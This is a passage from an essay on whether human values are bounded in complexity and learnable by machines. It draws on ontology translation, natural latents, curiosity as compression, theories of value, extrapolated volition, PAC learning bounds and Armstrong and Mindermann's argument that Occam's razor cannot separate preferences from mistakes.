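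Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *g* *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *f*) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub> *f*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ *f* *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> *g*) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub> *g*)

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *T*<sup>*x*</sup> is the table of probabilities for what action *x* does to each state, *A* is the table of probabilities for what the sensors show in each state, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

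De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search, repeated ten times from random starting points, gave the translation in the table. The last column applies it to a different goal.

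| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the second square from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal becomes slightly blurred because the new middle square has no exact counterpart.

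This gives some support to the idea of a bound. A fixed program could take any two such models and search for the best translation between them, so given both models, the new utility function needs little more description than the old one. A goal that was simple in the old model may look very complicated when written in terms of the new one, but all the added complexity comes from the models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It would also be little help to the woman with the incense, because the search returns the best translation it can find, however bad, and gives no guidance on what to put in place of a ghost.

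### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask instead which variables in one person's model can always be translated into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable can always be translated if it is sure to be a function of Bob's, whatever his turns out to be.

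The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that they are independent once we know it:

*P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

The bias of a die does this for two sets of rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second set from the first.

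Λ satisfies redundancy if one can work it out from either part alone:

Λ = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>)

For example, either of two small patches of a photograph may be enough to show the colour of the bicycle in it. In practice this is only roughly true, so Wentworth and Lorell allow some error. They require that someone who knows either part needs at most *ε* more bits, on average, to specify Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

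Their central theorem, "mediator determines redund", is that if a variable *M* satisfies mediation and another variable *R* (the "redund") satisfies redundancy, then *M* determines *R*. Suppose that we know *M* but are still unsure about *R*. We could learn *R* by looking at *X*<sub>1</sub>, and from *R* we would learn something about *X*<sub>2</sub>. But once we know *M*, we can't learn anything about *X*<sub>2</sub> from *X*<sub>1</sub>. So we can't have been unsure about *R*.

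Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because it is usually the same in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch needs 0.058 more bits on average to specify the majority in the first. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias needs at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

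The figure of 0.058 makes sense. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens with probability about 0.06, and the uncertainty about the majority is then roughly one bit.

The theorem about translation follows. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, then his determines hers. Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. He could equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so hers would also have to be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub>, which is the redundancy condition.

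The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. A thermometer in any sizeable region gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict those in a distant one. So if Alice cares about the temperature of her room, she need not worry about future changes in fundamental physics. Any later theory, however complicated, that makes the same predictions about two parts of the room and fully explains what they have in common must contain enough information to recover the temperature.

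The redundancy condition also limits how much information a variable can contain. If one can read the variable exactly from each part, it can't contain more information than the part that contains the least. For example, the colour of the bicycle can't contain more information than one patch of the photograph. But the rule for reading the variable might still be very long.

Natural latents do not always exist. The heights of two adult brothers are related, but neither is enough to work out exactly what the two heights have in common, so there is no natural latent between them. Much of what people care about may be like this. Two conversations with a friend both give evidence of her character, but neither is likely to be enough to work out everything that connects the two conversations.

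Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. The division matters because if the parts are two cupfuls of liquid described down to the last molecule, either one shows whether the lake contains H<sub>2</sub>O or XYZ, but the look and taste of each cupful would not be enough. The theorem does not apply to a person who believes in ghosts and one who doesn't if they expect different things to happen in an old house, as they may. Even if they agree on every prediction, the theorem gives no guarantee for a ghost's mood that nobody can infer from the evidence.

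### Do other minds need the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think natural latents could help explain why different minds often arrive at the same concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of minds will do so. Q Home's *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* does not rely on this hypothesis. It argues that the things human concepts refer to have fairly simple definitions even if no other kind of mind would use those concepts.

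Q Home's example is the class of objects that are easy to handle. A mind without hands might never think of this class. But if engineers gave an AI a mechanical hand, the class would become natural for the AI too, because picking things up would be one of the simplest actions it could take. The same is probably true of chairs, which would mean little to an intelligent jellyfish.

This makes Q Home's claim easier to defend than a claim about all minds, and lets it cover concepts that may not be natural latents. But the claim doesn't guarantee translation, because someone still has to find the human variable in a model that may not need it. Q Home proposes a test for this. A doctor who hears an uneducated patient describe something moving inside his body can tell whether she knows a scientific explanation that fits, or whether looking for one would take too much effort. Q Home thinks one could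 automate this test and apply it to any two models where one is simpler than the other.

Nobody has yet built such a test, and it might give the same result in cases that people want to distinguish. A search for ghosts would find nothing or continue until it became impractical. If integrated information theory is right, a search for a friend's consciousness might also become impractical, even though the friend is conscious.

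## Values that change as understanding grows

A woman who learns that her diamond is made of carbon will probably still want the same things, but some kinds of learning change what people want. A girl who likes puzzles learns algebra, and ten years later she cares about questions in number theory that she could not have understood as a child. If this process has no end, people may one day care about far more complicated things than they do now, even if their present values are limited in complexity.

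### Curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, proposed a simple model of wants that move on as a person learns. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an observer that stores everything it perceives and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. The fewer bits the observer needs to encode something, the more beautiful the thing is to that observer. Interest is the speed at which the number of bits falls. If *C*(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits that a compressor *p* needs for a history *h*, the reward for improving the compressor is

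reward = *C*(*p*<sub>old</sub>, *h*) − *C*(*p*<sub>new</sub>, *h*)

Both compressors have to encode the same history, so the observer earns nothing just by collecting more data. Suppose someone plays three recordings several times and needs the following numbers of bits to encode them:

| Recording | Before listening | After one hearing | After two | After three | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
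| A new song in a familiar style | 1,000 | 700 | 600 | 580 | 420 |
| A song the listener knows by heart | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

By this measure the well-known song is the most beautiful, but only the new song is interesting. Its reward falls from 300 bits to 100 and then to 20. Schmidhuber's first version, in 1990, rewarded the observer for its prediction errors, which could have kept it listening to the white noise forever. In 1991 he rewarded improvement in its predictions instead.

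People's curiosity shows a similar pattern. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people were most curious about a general-knowledge question when they were moderately confident of the answer. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), participants kept exploring an environment while their predictions were improving quickly, and tended to leave as the improvement slowed. An earlier study of computer games, *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (2014), found no such effect. Players' ratings of their own progress had almost no correlation with their real progress or with the games they chose. But the players hardly improved, so there was little progress to notice.

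The rule for curiosity is short, but nobody could list in advance everything it will make a person curious about, because each new target depends on what the person already knows. This is less of a problem for Q Home's claim than it first appears, because Schmidhuber's observer pursues only patterns that it expects to learn with reasonable effort, and a pattern that is too hard bores it as much as noise does. He thinks this is why Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music, which has a complicated structure, appeals more to people who have studied it. So people are always curious about things slightly beyond what they understand but still within reach, though those things may become much harder over a lifetime.

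Curiosity also runs out unless the world keeps supplying new patterns. A listener who at first needed 1,000 bits to encode a recording can save at most 1,000 bits by finding patterns in it.

### Wanting the final theory

Some physicists want the final theory of physics for its own sake. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* describes a bubble of things people can comprehend, whose outermost layer contains the last theory of physics that makes some intuitive sense. Q Home regards everything beyond that layer as noise whose internal structure people don't care about, but these physicists do care about that structure.

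Suppose the theory takes 10<sup>20</sup> bits to write down, about 200,000 times the storage capacity of all the synapses in a brain. The physicist wants somebody to really understand it. She must want more than for the theory to be true, since nature follows its laws whether or not anyone knows them. She would not be satisfied if a machine printed the theory and locked it in a vault, and she would refuse a drug that gave her the feeling of having understood it.

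No human brain could hold the understanding she wants, so she might have to settle for a summary. But she can still want to understand the whole theory, because the short phrase "whatever the basic laws are" refers to it, much as Oscar's wish referred to the liquid in his glass.

On Schmidhuber's account, a physicist enjoys making progress toward shorter descriptions of the world. Newton's law of gravity gave physicists a shorter description of falling apples and many other things, and Einstein's theory then explained deviations that Newton's had left over. Once she had fully absorbed the final theory, she would have nothing left to compress and would be bored with it. This may be true of some physicists, but another might be delighted to hear on her deathbed that a former student had found the theory, even though she had no time left to learn it.

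Q Home could say that her desire grew out of an older liking for simpler explanations, as with the mathematician who loves the monster group. But the exception would then cover what may be the most complicated thing there is.

### Wanting a better mind

TristanTrim, who had asked Q Home about the Mandelbrot set, later explained why. TristanTrim wanted to improve the abilities of his or her mind. A better mind could have finer preferences, and TristanTrim already preferred some of these possible future preferences to others. The improved mind could then improve itself again, and so on. Even if people now care only about fairly simple variables, they might want to become beings who can care about arbitrarily complicated ones.

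Q Home answered that the principle needs to be true only of people's current values, which should be enough to keep an AI from doing harm. Q Home did not want to dictate what people should care about later. Elsewhere in the discussion, Q Home restricted the claim to the time before humans start modifying themselves without limit.

This narrowing saves the claim, but the wish for a better mind is itself a current value. TristanTrim suspected that wanting to have certain preferences in future was much the same as already having them. That isn't quite right, since a boy who wants to develop a taste for olives does not yet like them. But he already wants his tastes to change, and anyone who kept them as they are would frustrate that wish.

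Q Home could treat this wish the same way as care for a friend. People can't judge every detail of a much finer set of preferences, but they can ask whether the person who has them would still be kind, honest and loyal to old friends. This works well for a single step, but over many steps each version of the person judges only the next one. Suppose a person has 100 important traits and each version is happy to replace any one of them. After 100 steps none of the original traits may be left, and the first version might be horrified by the last. TristanTrim hoped that such a process would end with a mind that wanted to stay as it was.

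### How fast the limit can grow

The limit on a person's values can rise only as fast as the person learns. Let *V*<sub>0</sub> be a full description of the person's present values, let *E*<sub>1</sub>, *E*<sub>2</sub> and so on be what they learn in each period, and let *F* be the rule by which new knowledge changes their values:

*V*<sub>*n*</sub> = *F*(*V*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *E*<sub>*n*</sub>)

A program that contains the present values, the rule and everything the person learns can apply the rule *n* times and print the result. Therefore

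*K*(*V*<sub>*n*</sub>) ≤ *K*(*V*<sub>0</sub>) + *K*(*F*) + *K*(*E*<sub>1</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*n*</sub>) + O(log *n*)

The last term grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. It covers the number of rounds, which the program needs in order to stop at the right point. This assumes that each piece of the program marks its own end. If people also change how they revise their values, we can count the revision rule as part of *V*.

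Suppose first that someone learns nothing new and only reflects. A million rounds of reflection add about 20 bits to the limit, because 20 bits can represent any number up to a million. If the person's values settle, the program can stop at the first round that changes nothing, so the number of rounds can be left out. The resulting values may still be very different from the original ones and very hard to predict, just as a short formula produces digits of pi that look random.

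Learning can add much more. At 10 bits per second, someone who lived for 800 years could take in about 170 billion bits, ten times as much as in a normal life. A mind that could use everything its eyes collect, roughly one billion bits per second, would take in about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits a year. It would also need a much larger memory, because that is some 40 times what a brain's synapses can store. These figures are upper limits on how much learning could add to values, because most knowledge doesn't change them. For example, memorising a telephone directory means learning millions of bits, but it probably doesn't change what a person wants.

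The complexity of people's values is therefore limited at any given moment, but it may have no single limit that holds for all time. If the world always contains more to learn, and people always become able to learn it, that complexity could eventually exceed any given number.

Chance can add information too. An old online discussion, *Complexity based moral values*, gives an informal version of the inequality, in which the complexity of a computation limits the complexity of its output. A commenter asked whether random events had contributed a lot to human morality. The original poster imagined a simulation of evolution that produced a recognisably moral society only once in a trillion runs. Picking out one successful run would take just 40 bits. The commenter objected that human values also include what makes food tasty or people attractive, and saw no reason for these to be simple. The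 objection is sound, because 40 bits would pick out some moral society but not ours. To reproduce exactly what humans want, the program would need a record of every accident that shaped those wants, and these accidents belong among the *E*s in the formula.

### Values as dispositions

So far, *V* has stood for whatever a person wants at a given time, but philosophers disagree about whether this is what a value is. If people's wants change because they have come closer to the truth about what is valuable, a limit on their wants may not be a limit on values.

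The philosopher David Lewis offered a theory of value that stays close to people's actual psychology. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published ten years earlier), he held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. By "valuing" he meant wanting to want, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when a person imagines the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

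On this theory the brain sets the limit, because both the disposition and the imagining are in the brain. TristanTrim also came closest to being right on this theory. If valuing is wanting to want, then someone who wants finer preferences, and would still want them after imagining them vividly, values what those preferences are for. But people can imagine only what their brains can represent, so this doesn't yet include preferences entirely beyond them.

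The best reason to accept a theory of this kind is that it explains why values motivate people. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's paper first appeared, Michael Smith sets out three plausible claims that are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, they are connected with motivation, and motivation requires desire. People can usually believe that something is so without caring, so it is puzzling that a moral belief should bring a desire with it. The puzzle becomes easier if a belief about what is valuable is a belief about what one would desire.

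The main objection is that values then seem to depend too much on what we happen to be like. Cruelty, for example, might have been good if humans had evolved to enjoy it. Lewis denied that his theory implied this, but admitted that it "comes too close for comfort". People may also have different dispositions, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls a recurring problem for such theories. This matters less for the limit on complexity, because each person's values are still limited by that person's brain, even if two people would value different things under ideal conditions. There may then be few values that count as "ours".

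### What a wiser self would want

Other theories idealize the person further. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all, and has no personal stake. Campbell (2018) defends a version in which the observer is also benevolent.

In Peter Railton's 1986 theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. An essay co-written by the LessWrong author crazy88 explains why this ideal self gives advice instead of simply wanting things. A woman who plans to see a film needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would advise her to.

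Under such a theory, a person's good can have a short description relative to the person and the facts:

*K*(a person's good | the relevant facts) ≤ *K*(person) + *K*(procedure) + *C*

where the procedure is whatever turns an ordinary person into an ideal adviser. Sometimes the relevant facts come to a single bit, such as which of two glasses contains bleach. But if full information includes endlessly complicated physics, and some of it would change the adviser's mind, nothing limits the complexity of the advice.

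A short description may take enormous work to apply, as with winning at Go. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky made a similar comparison with chess. A programmer can define a perfect move exactly as one that leads to the best result the player can force. No real computer could search every continuation to find it, but the definition gives programmers something to approximate, unlike an instruction to make "wise" moves.

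Yudkowsky had proposed such a definition for the goals of a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act on the result only where people's wishes would agree. He describes three ways in which the answer could be unclear:

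- Spread is unpredictability. A man may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can work out.
- Muddle is inconsistency, as when he would want the banana only if he didn't get it.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. At a long distance, the present person finds it "blankly incomprehensible".

This goes well beyond what the comprehension principle allows. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would probably not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. He wants such distant wishes to count for much more as reasons to prevent something than as reasons to bring it about.

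The best argument for relying on what an improved self would want is that people have been badly wrong before. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* imagines that the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They could not have listed the moral ideas of later centuries. But they could have told it to find out what they would want if they knew more and had heard more arguments, and this might have led it to some of those ideas.

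Learning need not change a person's values under LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, which identifies what is right with the result of extrapolating the speaker's present mind. That result is fixed, though nobody can fully compute it, so people who change their minds after a good argument have improved their estimate of it. If a pill made someone want to kill, killing would not become right, because "right" would still refer to the result of extrapolating their mind as it was before the pill. One objection is that people can sensibly ask whether that result would really be good, which suggests that being good and being the result are not the same. The page's reply is that an identity can be true even if it takes a lot of thought to see.

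In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised the harder problem that there may be no single adviser to consult. A man's ideal self at 20 might disagree with his ideal self at 60. To compare possible lives, an adviser might also have to live each one, forget it before living the next, and finally remember them all. Regaining so many memories at once could drive the adviser mad or distort their judgement. And an adviser used to perfection might decide that an ordinary person would be better off dead.

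crazy88 and the essay's other author suggest simulating many versions of the person, who would vote and bargain in a kind of parliament. No version would have to live every life, so this avoids most of the problems, although the versions might still think too little of ordinary lives. A parliament need not make the description much longer, because one program could generate all its members, but it would greatly increase the amount of computation.

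The description may not be short. Arbital concedes that even phrases such as "know more" seem complicated and depend on people's values. For example, hearing an argument is supposed to count as an improvement, but looking at a picture that scrambles the brain is not. A procedure that could tell good influences from bad might need to already contain many of the values it was meant to discover.

### Values that don't depend on people

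Robust moral realists, such as David Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau, believe that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, or would want after any amount of reflection. If they are right, nothing about human minds limits how complicated the good can be. It may have a short description, as some utilitarians think, but it could also depend on details that no human brain could hold, and its full description might never end.

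Enoch's main argument is that people deciding what to do are entitled to believe in truths about what is better, because they have to assume that some options really are better than others. Physicists are similarly entitled to believe in electrons because they can't explain their results without them. A follower of Lewis or Railton could answer that deliberation needs only the assumption that one might choose wrongly. Someone choosing a career can be wrong about what she would want if she knew more, even if there is no further truth about which career is better.

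Realism also faces a problem if some moral truths are too complex to guide action. Suppose the correct rule for dividing medicine between two patients takes 10<sup>20</sup> bits to state and has no useful approximation. No doctor could follow it. Smith points out that people judge their options in order to act, so a moral truth that nobody could use seems to lack the practical role that moral truths are supposed to have.

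Realists can reply that a truth doesn't stop being true because people can't reach it. Surgeons in 1750 didn't know about germs, but it would still have been better for their patients if they had washed their hands, even though nobody should blame them for what they couldn't have known. In the same way, one division of the medicine might be better even though no doctor has a duty to find it. Realists can also borrow an example from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires people to answer a letter written in the third person in the third person, and somebody can know this rule without caring about it. If moral truths are like this, they can be true without motivating anyone.

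The germs are an easier case than the medicine, because people eventually discovered them. A truth that nobody could discover would not affect anyone's choices, but it could still matter to a doctor who wants to do what is truly best rather than what merely seems best to her. Her idea of what she wants is simple, but if the realists are right, there may be no limit to the complexity of the thing itself.

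## Whether bounded values can be learned

A machine can serve people's present values only if those values have a finite description and the machine can find it, or something close to it, from limited evidence. The number of examples a learner needs grows only in proportion to the length of the description, which makes the search easier in one respect than it sounds.

### How many examples are enough

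Suppose a machine has to learn which outcomes a woman approves of. She approves or disapproves of outcomes picked at random, and the machine looks for a rule that fits all her answers. Suppose also that some rule *K* bits long would predict her answers perfectly. There are 2<sup>*K*</sup> strings of *K* bits, so the machine has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> rules of that length to choose from.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction *ε* of outcomes. The chance that a particular bad rule fits *m* answers in a row is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−*εm*</sup>. The chance that any bad rule fits them all is therefore less than 2<sup>*K*</sup>e<sup>−*εm*</sup>. To keep this chance below some small number *δ*, it is enough that

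*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))

This is one of the simplest theorems about "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a theory the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The table shows how many examples make it 99% certain that the machine's rule is at least 99% accurate. The last column assumes the woman answers a question every five seconds for eight hours a day.

| Length of the rule | Examples that are enough | Time to answer them |
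|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 70,000 | 12 days |
| 200,000 bits (a separate liking for each of 40,000 things) | 14 million | 7 years |
| 1 million bits | 69 million | 33 years |
| 23 billion bits (all that a person could inherit and learn) | 1.6 trillion | 760,000 years |

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible rules but requires only about 69 more examples. A patient person could teach a machine a thousand-bit rule, but a million-bit rule would take most of a working life. Nobody could answer enough questions to teach a rule of 23 billion bits. Language models train on trillions of words, though, which might contain even that many examples of the values people share.

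The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, and a machine may need far fewer. But each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so no method is guaranteed to identify one of 2<sup>*K*</sup> rules with fewer than *K* answers.

The theorem holds for any language fixed before the answers come in. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional complexity of the woman's values, given the concepts the machine starts with.

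### Consistent choices are easier to learn

Economists usually assume that people choose consistently. A choice function specifies which item someone would pick from each possible menu, and it is rational if the person has a single ranking of all the items and always picks the highest-ranked one available. Ten dishes can form 1,013 menus of two or more dishes. Describing a diner's choices from these menus would take about 2,290 bits if they followed no pattern, but 22 bits are enough if he chooses by a ranking.

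Kalai (2003) proved in *Learnability and rationality of choice* that a learner can predict rational choices among *N* alternatives after a number of examples proportional to *N*. He also proved that no class of choice functions that treats all the alternatives alike is easier to learn than rational choice.

Learning what a whole society would choose may be much harder. In an earlier version, Kalai (2001) conjectured that the choices of a large society can never be learned if they really combine the choices of its members. Even when every voter has a ranking, the society may have no ranking to learn, because one majority may prefer soup to salad, another salad to pasta, and a third pasta to soup.

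Real people are not perfectly consistent either. If the woman sometimes contradicts herself, the factor 1/*ε* in the theorem becomes roughly 1/*ε*<sup>2</sup>, so 99% accuracy requires something like a hundred times as many examples. *Learnability and Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* examines models that allow for more of the ways people deal with uncertainty. These models are more flexible than the classic one, which also makes them more prone to overfitting, or fitting the accidents of the data instead of the pattern.

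All these results concern the number of examples needed, not the time it takes to find a rule that fits them. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> rules of 1,000 bits, so no computer could try them one by one. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) reviews proofs that some simple-looking kinds of rule have no efficient learning method, assuming certain famous problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe. One kind has the form "an act is wrong if it hurts someone who did not agree to it, or if it breaks a promise and saves nobody". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, doubts that a machine could learn human values in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

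These proofs are weak grounds for pessimism about values. They concern the hardest cases in a whole class of rules, and some of them apply only if the learner has to state its answer in a particular form. A machine can efficiently learn the rule about hurting and promising if it is allowed to rewrite "A and B, or C and D" as a longer list of simple conditions. Children also learn to predict fairly well what other people will approve of, so the task can't be hopeless for every learner.

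### Telling aims from mistakes

Knowing what people want takes more than predicting what they choose, because a machine also has to tell their aims from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation is enough to do this.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy *π* specifies what the person does in every situation. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, bias and foolishness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

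*p*(*R*) = *π*

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the policy perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Their first theorem is that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce *π*. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

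Suppose a beginner loses a game of Go. Her moves are compatible with at least five accounts of what she wants:

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| To win | She tries to win but makes mistakes | (*p*, *R*) |
| To lose | She always acts as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants | (−*p*, −*R*) |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever she wants | (*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) |
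| To make exactly these moves | She does whatever she wants most at each step | (*p*<sub>*g*</sub>, *R*<sub>*π*</sub>) |
| Not to make these moves | She does whatever she wants least at each step | (−*p*<sub>*g*</sub>, −*R*<sub>*π*</sub>) |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. A machine that accepted the wrong account could do great harm. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one. If a machine knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

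Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, is the natural way to rule out the odd accounts of the beginner. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't work here if simplicity means low Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, and can then build a degenerate pair from the policy in a few more steps. So for some small constant *c*, every compatible pair satisfies

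*K*(*p*<sub>*π*</sub>, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*

and the same is true of the other two degenerate pairs. They are therefore all within *c* bits of the simplest pair.

The account in which she wants to lose is also about as simple as the one in which she wants to win. The planner −*p* reverses the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. Reversing two signs takes very little code, which gives

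|*K*(−*p*, −*R*) − *K*(*p*, *R*)| ≤ *c*

These results require a reasonable programming language, one in which such steps have short programs and which isn't designed to favour the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that fits human judgements about who is being irrational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, people whose social security numbers ended in high digits were willing to pay more for goods after thinking about those digits, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each such choice departs from what the person really wants, whereas in a degenerate pair this is trivial. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions, so the policy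 may not determine them. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. Perhaps the beginner makes the moves she does because she wants to win and plays badly. If so, the shortest program for her moves might contain her wish to win and her way of playing. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra steps, so the true pair would be the simplest.

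The same reasoning applies in physics, where physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. Starting with an empty universe and adding the law "and then everything happens exactly as it does" would fit the same events, but nobody gives up on Occam's razor because of this. The true laws are very probably part of the shortest description of the events.

Armstrong answers that physicists mainly want to predict, whereas someone who wants to help a person has to separate preferences from mistakes even after predicting everything the person will do. His follow-up, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, makes the same distinction. The brain may also not be divided into one part that stores goals and another that pursues them. If it has many parts that do a bit of both, the shortest program for someone's behaviour will not contain a reward function that a machine could copy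 out.

So Occam's razor may help more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow, but it is unlikely to be enough. Even if the true pair is the simplest, the reversed pair is only a few bits longer, and which of the two is shorter could depend on the programming language. Learning people's values also requires assuming that they are usually better than chance at getting what they want.

This assumption takes about one bit to specify, and it determines whether the machine helps the beginner to win or to lose. Others may take many more bits. Most people think it is irrational to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, but not irrational to pay more because it tastes better. A machine needs enough assumptions to sort thousands of such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must already share many of these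 assumptions.

### Far from familiar cases

The PAC theorem is also limited even for predicting choices, because it guarantees accuracy only for outcomes that come up as often as they did among the examples. David Manheim, who had argued that people value delicious food without comprehending it, made a related objection to Q Home. He said that people can taste a dish and judge it, but sampling a function at the points they can reach doesn't let them be certain of its value anywhere else.

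Suppose a cook offers a man soups with up to five grams of salt per litre, and he likes each one better than the less salty one before it. A straight line fits his ratings very well, but it also predicts that he would love soup with 100 grams of salt per litre, about three times as salty as the sea. A machine that used the line to find the best soup would add as much salt as it could, because the predicted rating keeps rising with the salt.

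The size of this problem is easy to state. Let *r* be the largest factor by which any outcome becomes more common after training than it was among the examples. Then

error after training ≤ *r* × error among the examples

With an error of 1% and an *r* of 100, the guarantee is worthless. To restore it, the machine needs a hundred times as many examples, or about seven billion for a rule of a million bits. For outcomes that never came up in training, *r* is infinite and no number of examples is enough. This matters most for powerful machines because they can bring about outcomes that nobody has seen.

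Q Home answered that if values can be learned at all, some bias towards simplicity must make this possible, and that it would be strange if this bias were unrelated to how human minds simplify things. Manheim thought that was "a very big 'if'", because philosophers have tried for millennia to find a simple account of values without agreeing on one. But learners only need a bias that makes them generalise roughly as people do, not an account that philosophers would accept. People seem to have such a bias, since they often agree about cases that are new to all of them.

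de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, explains how such agreement is possible. He calls the difficulty the value generalization problem. He has never met a scorpion in his bedroom, so nothing he has done shows that he would mind one. Yet he is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, about whom he knows nothing, would not want one there either. He infers this from other things that the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as staying healthy.

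His proposal is that people value most things because of what they expect those things to lead to. If *r*(*o*) is how much someone cares about an outcome *o* for its own sake, and *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the things it might affect, its total value is

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Impact(*o*, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where the impact on each thing is the difference that *o* makes to its expected value. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose she believes that it lowers her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her, even if she doesn't care about it for its own sake.

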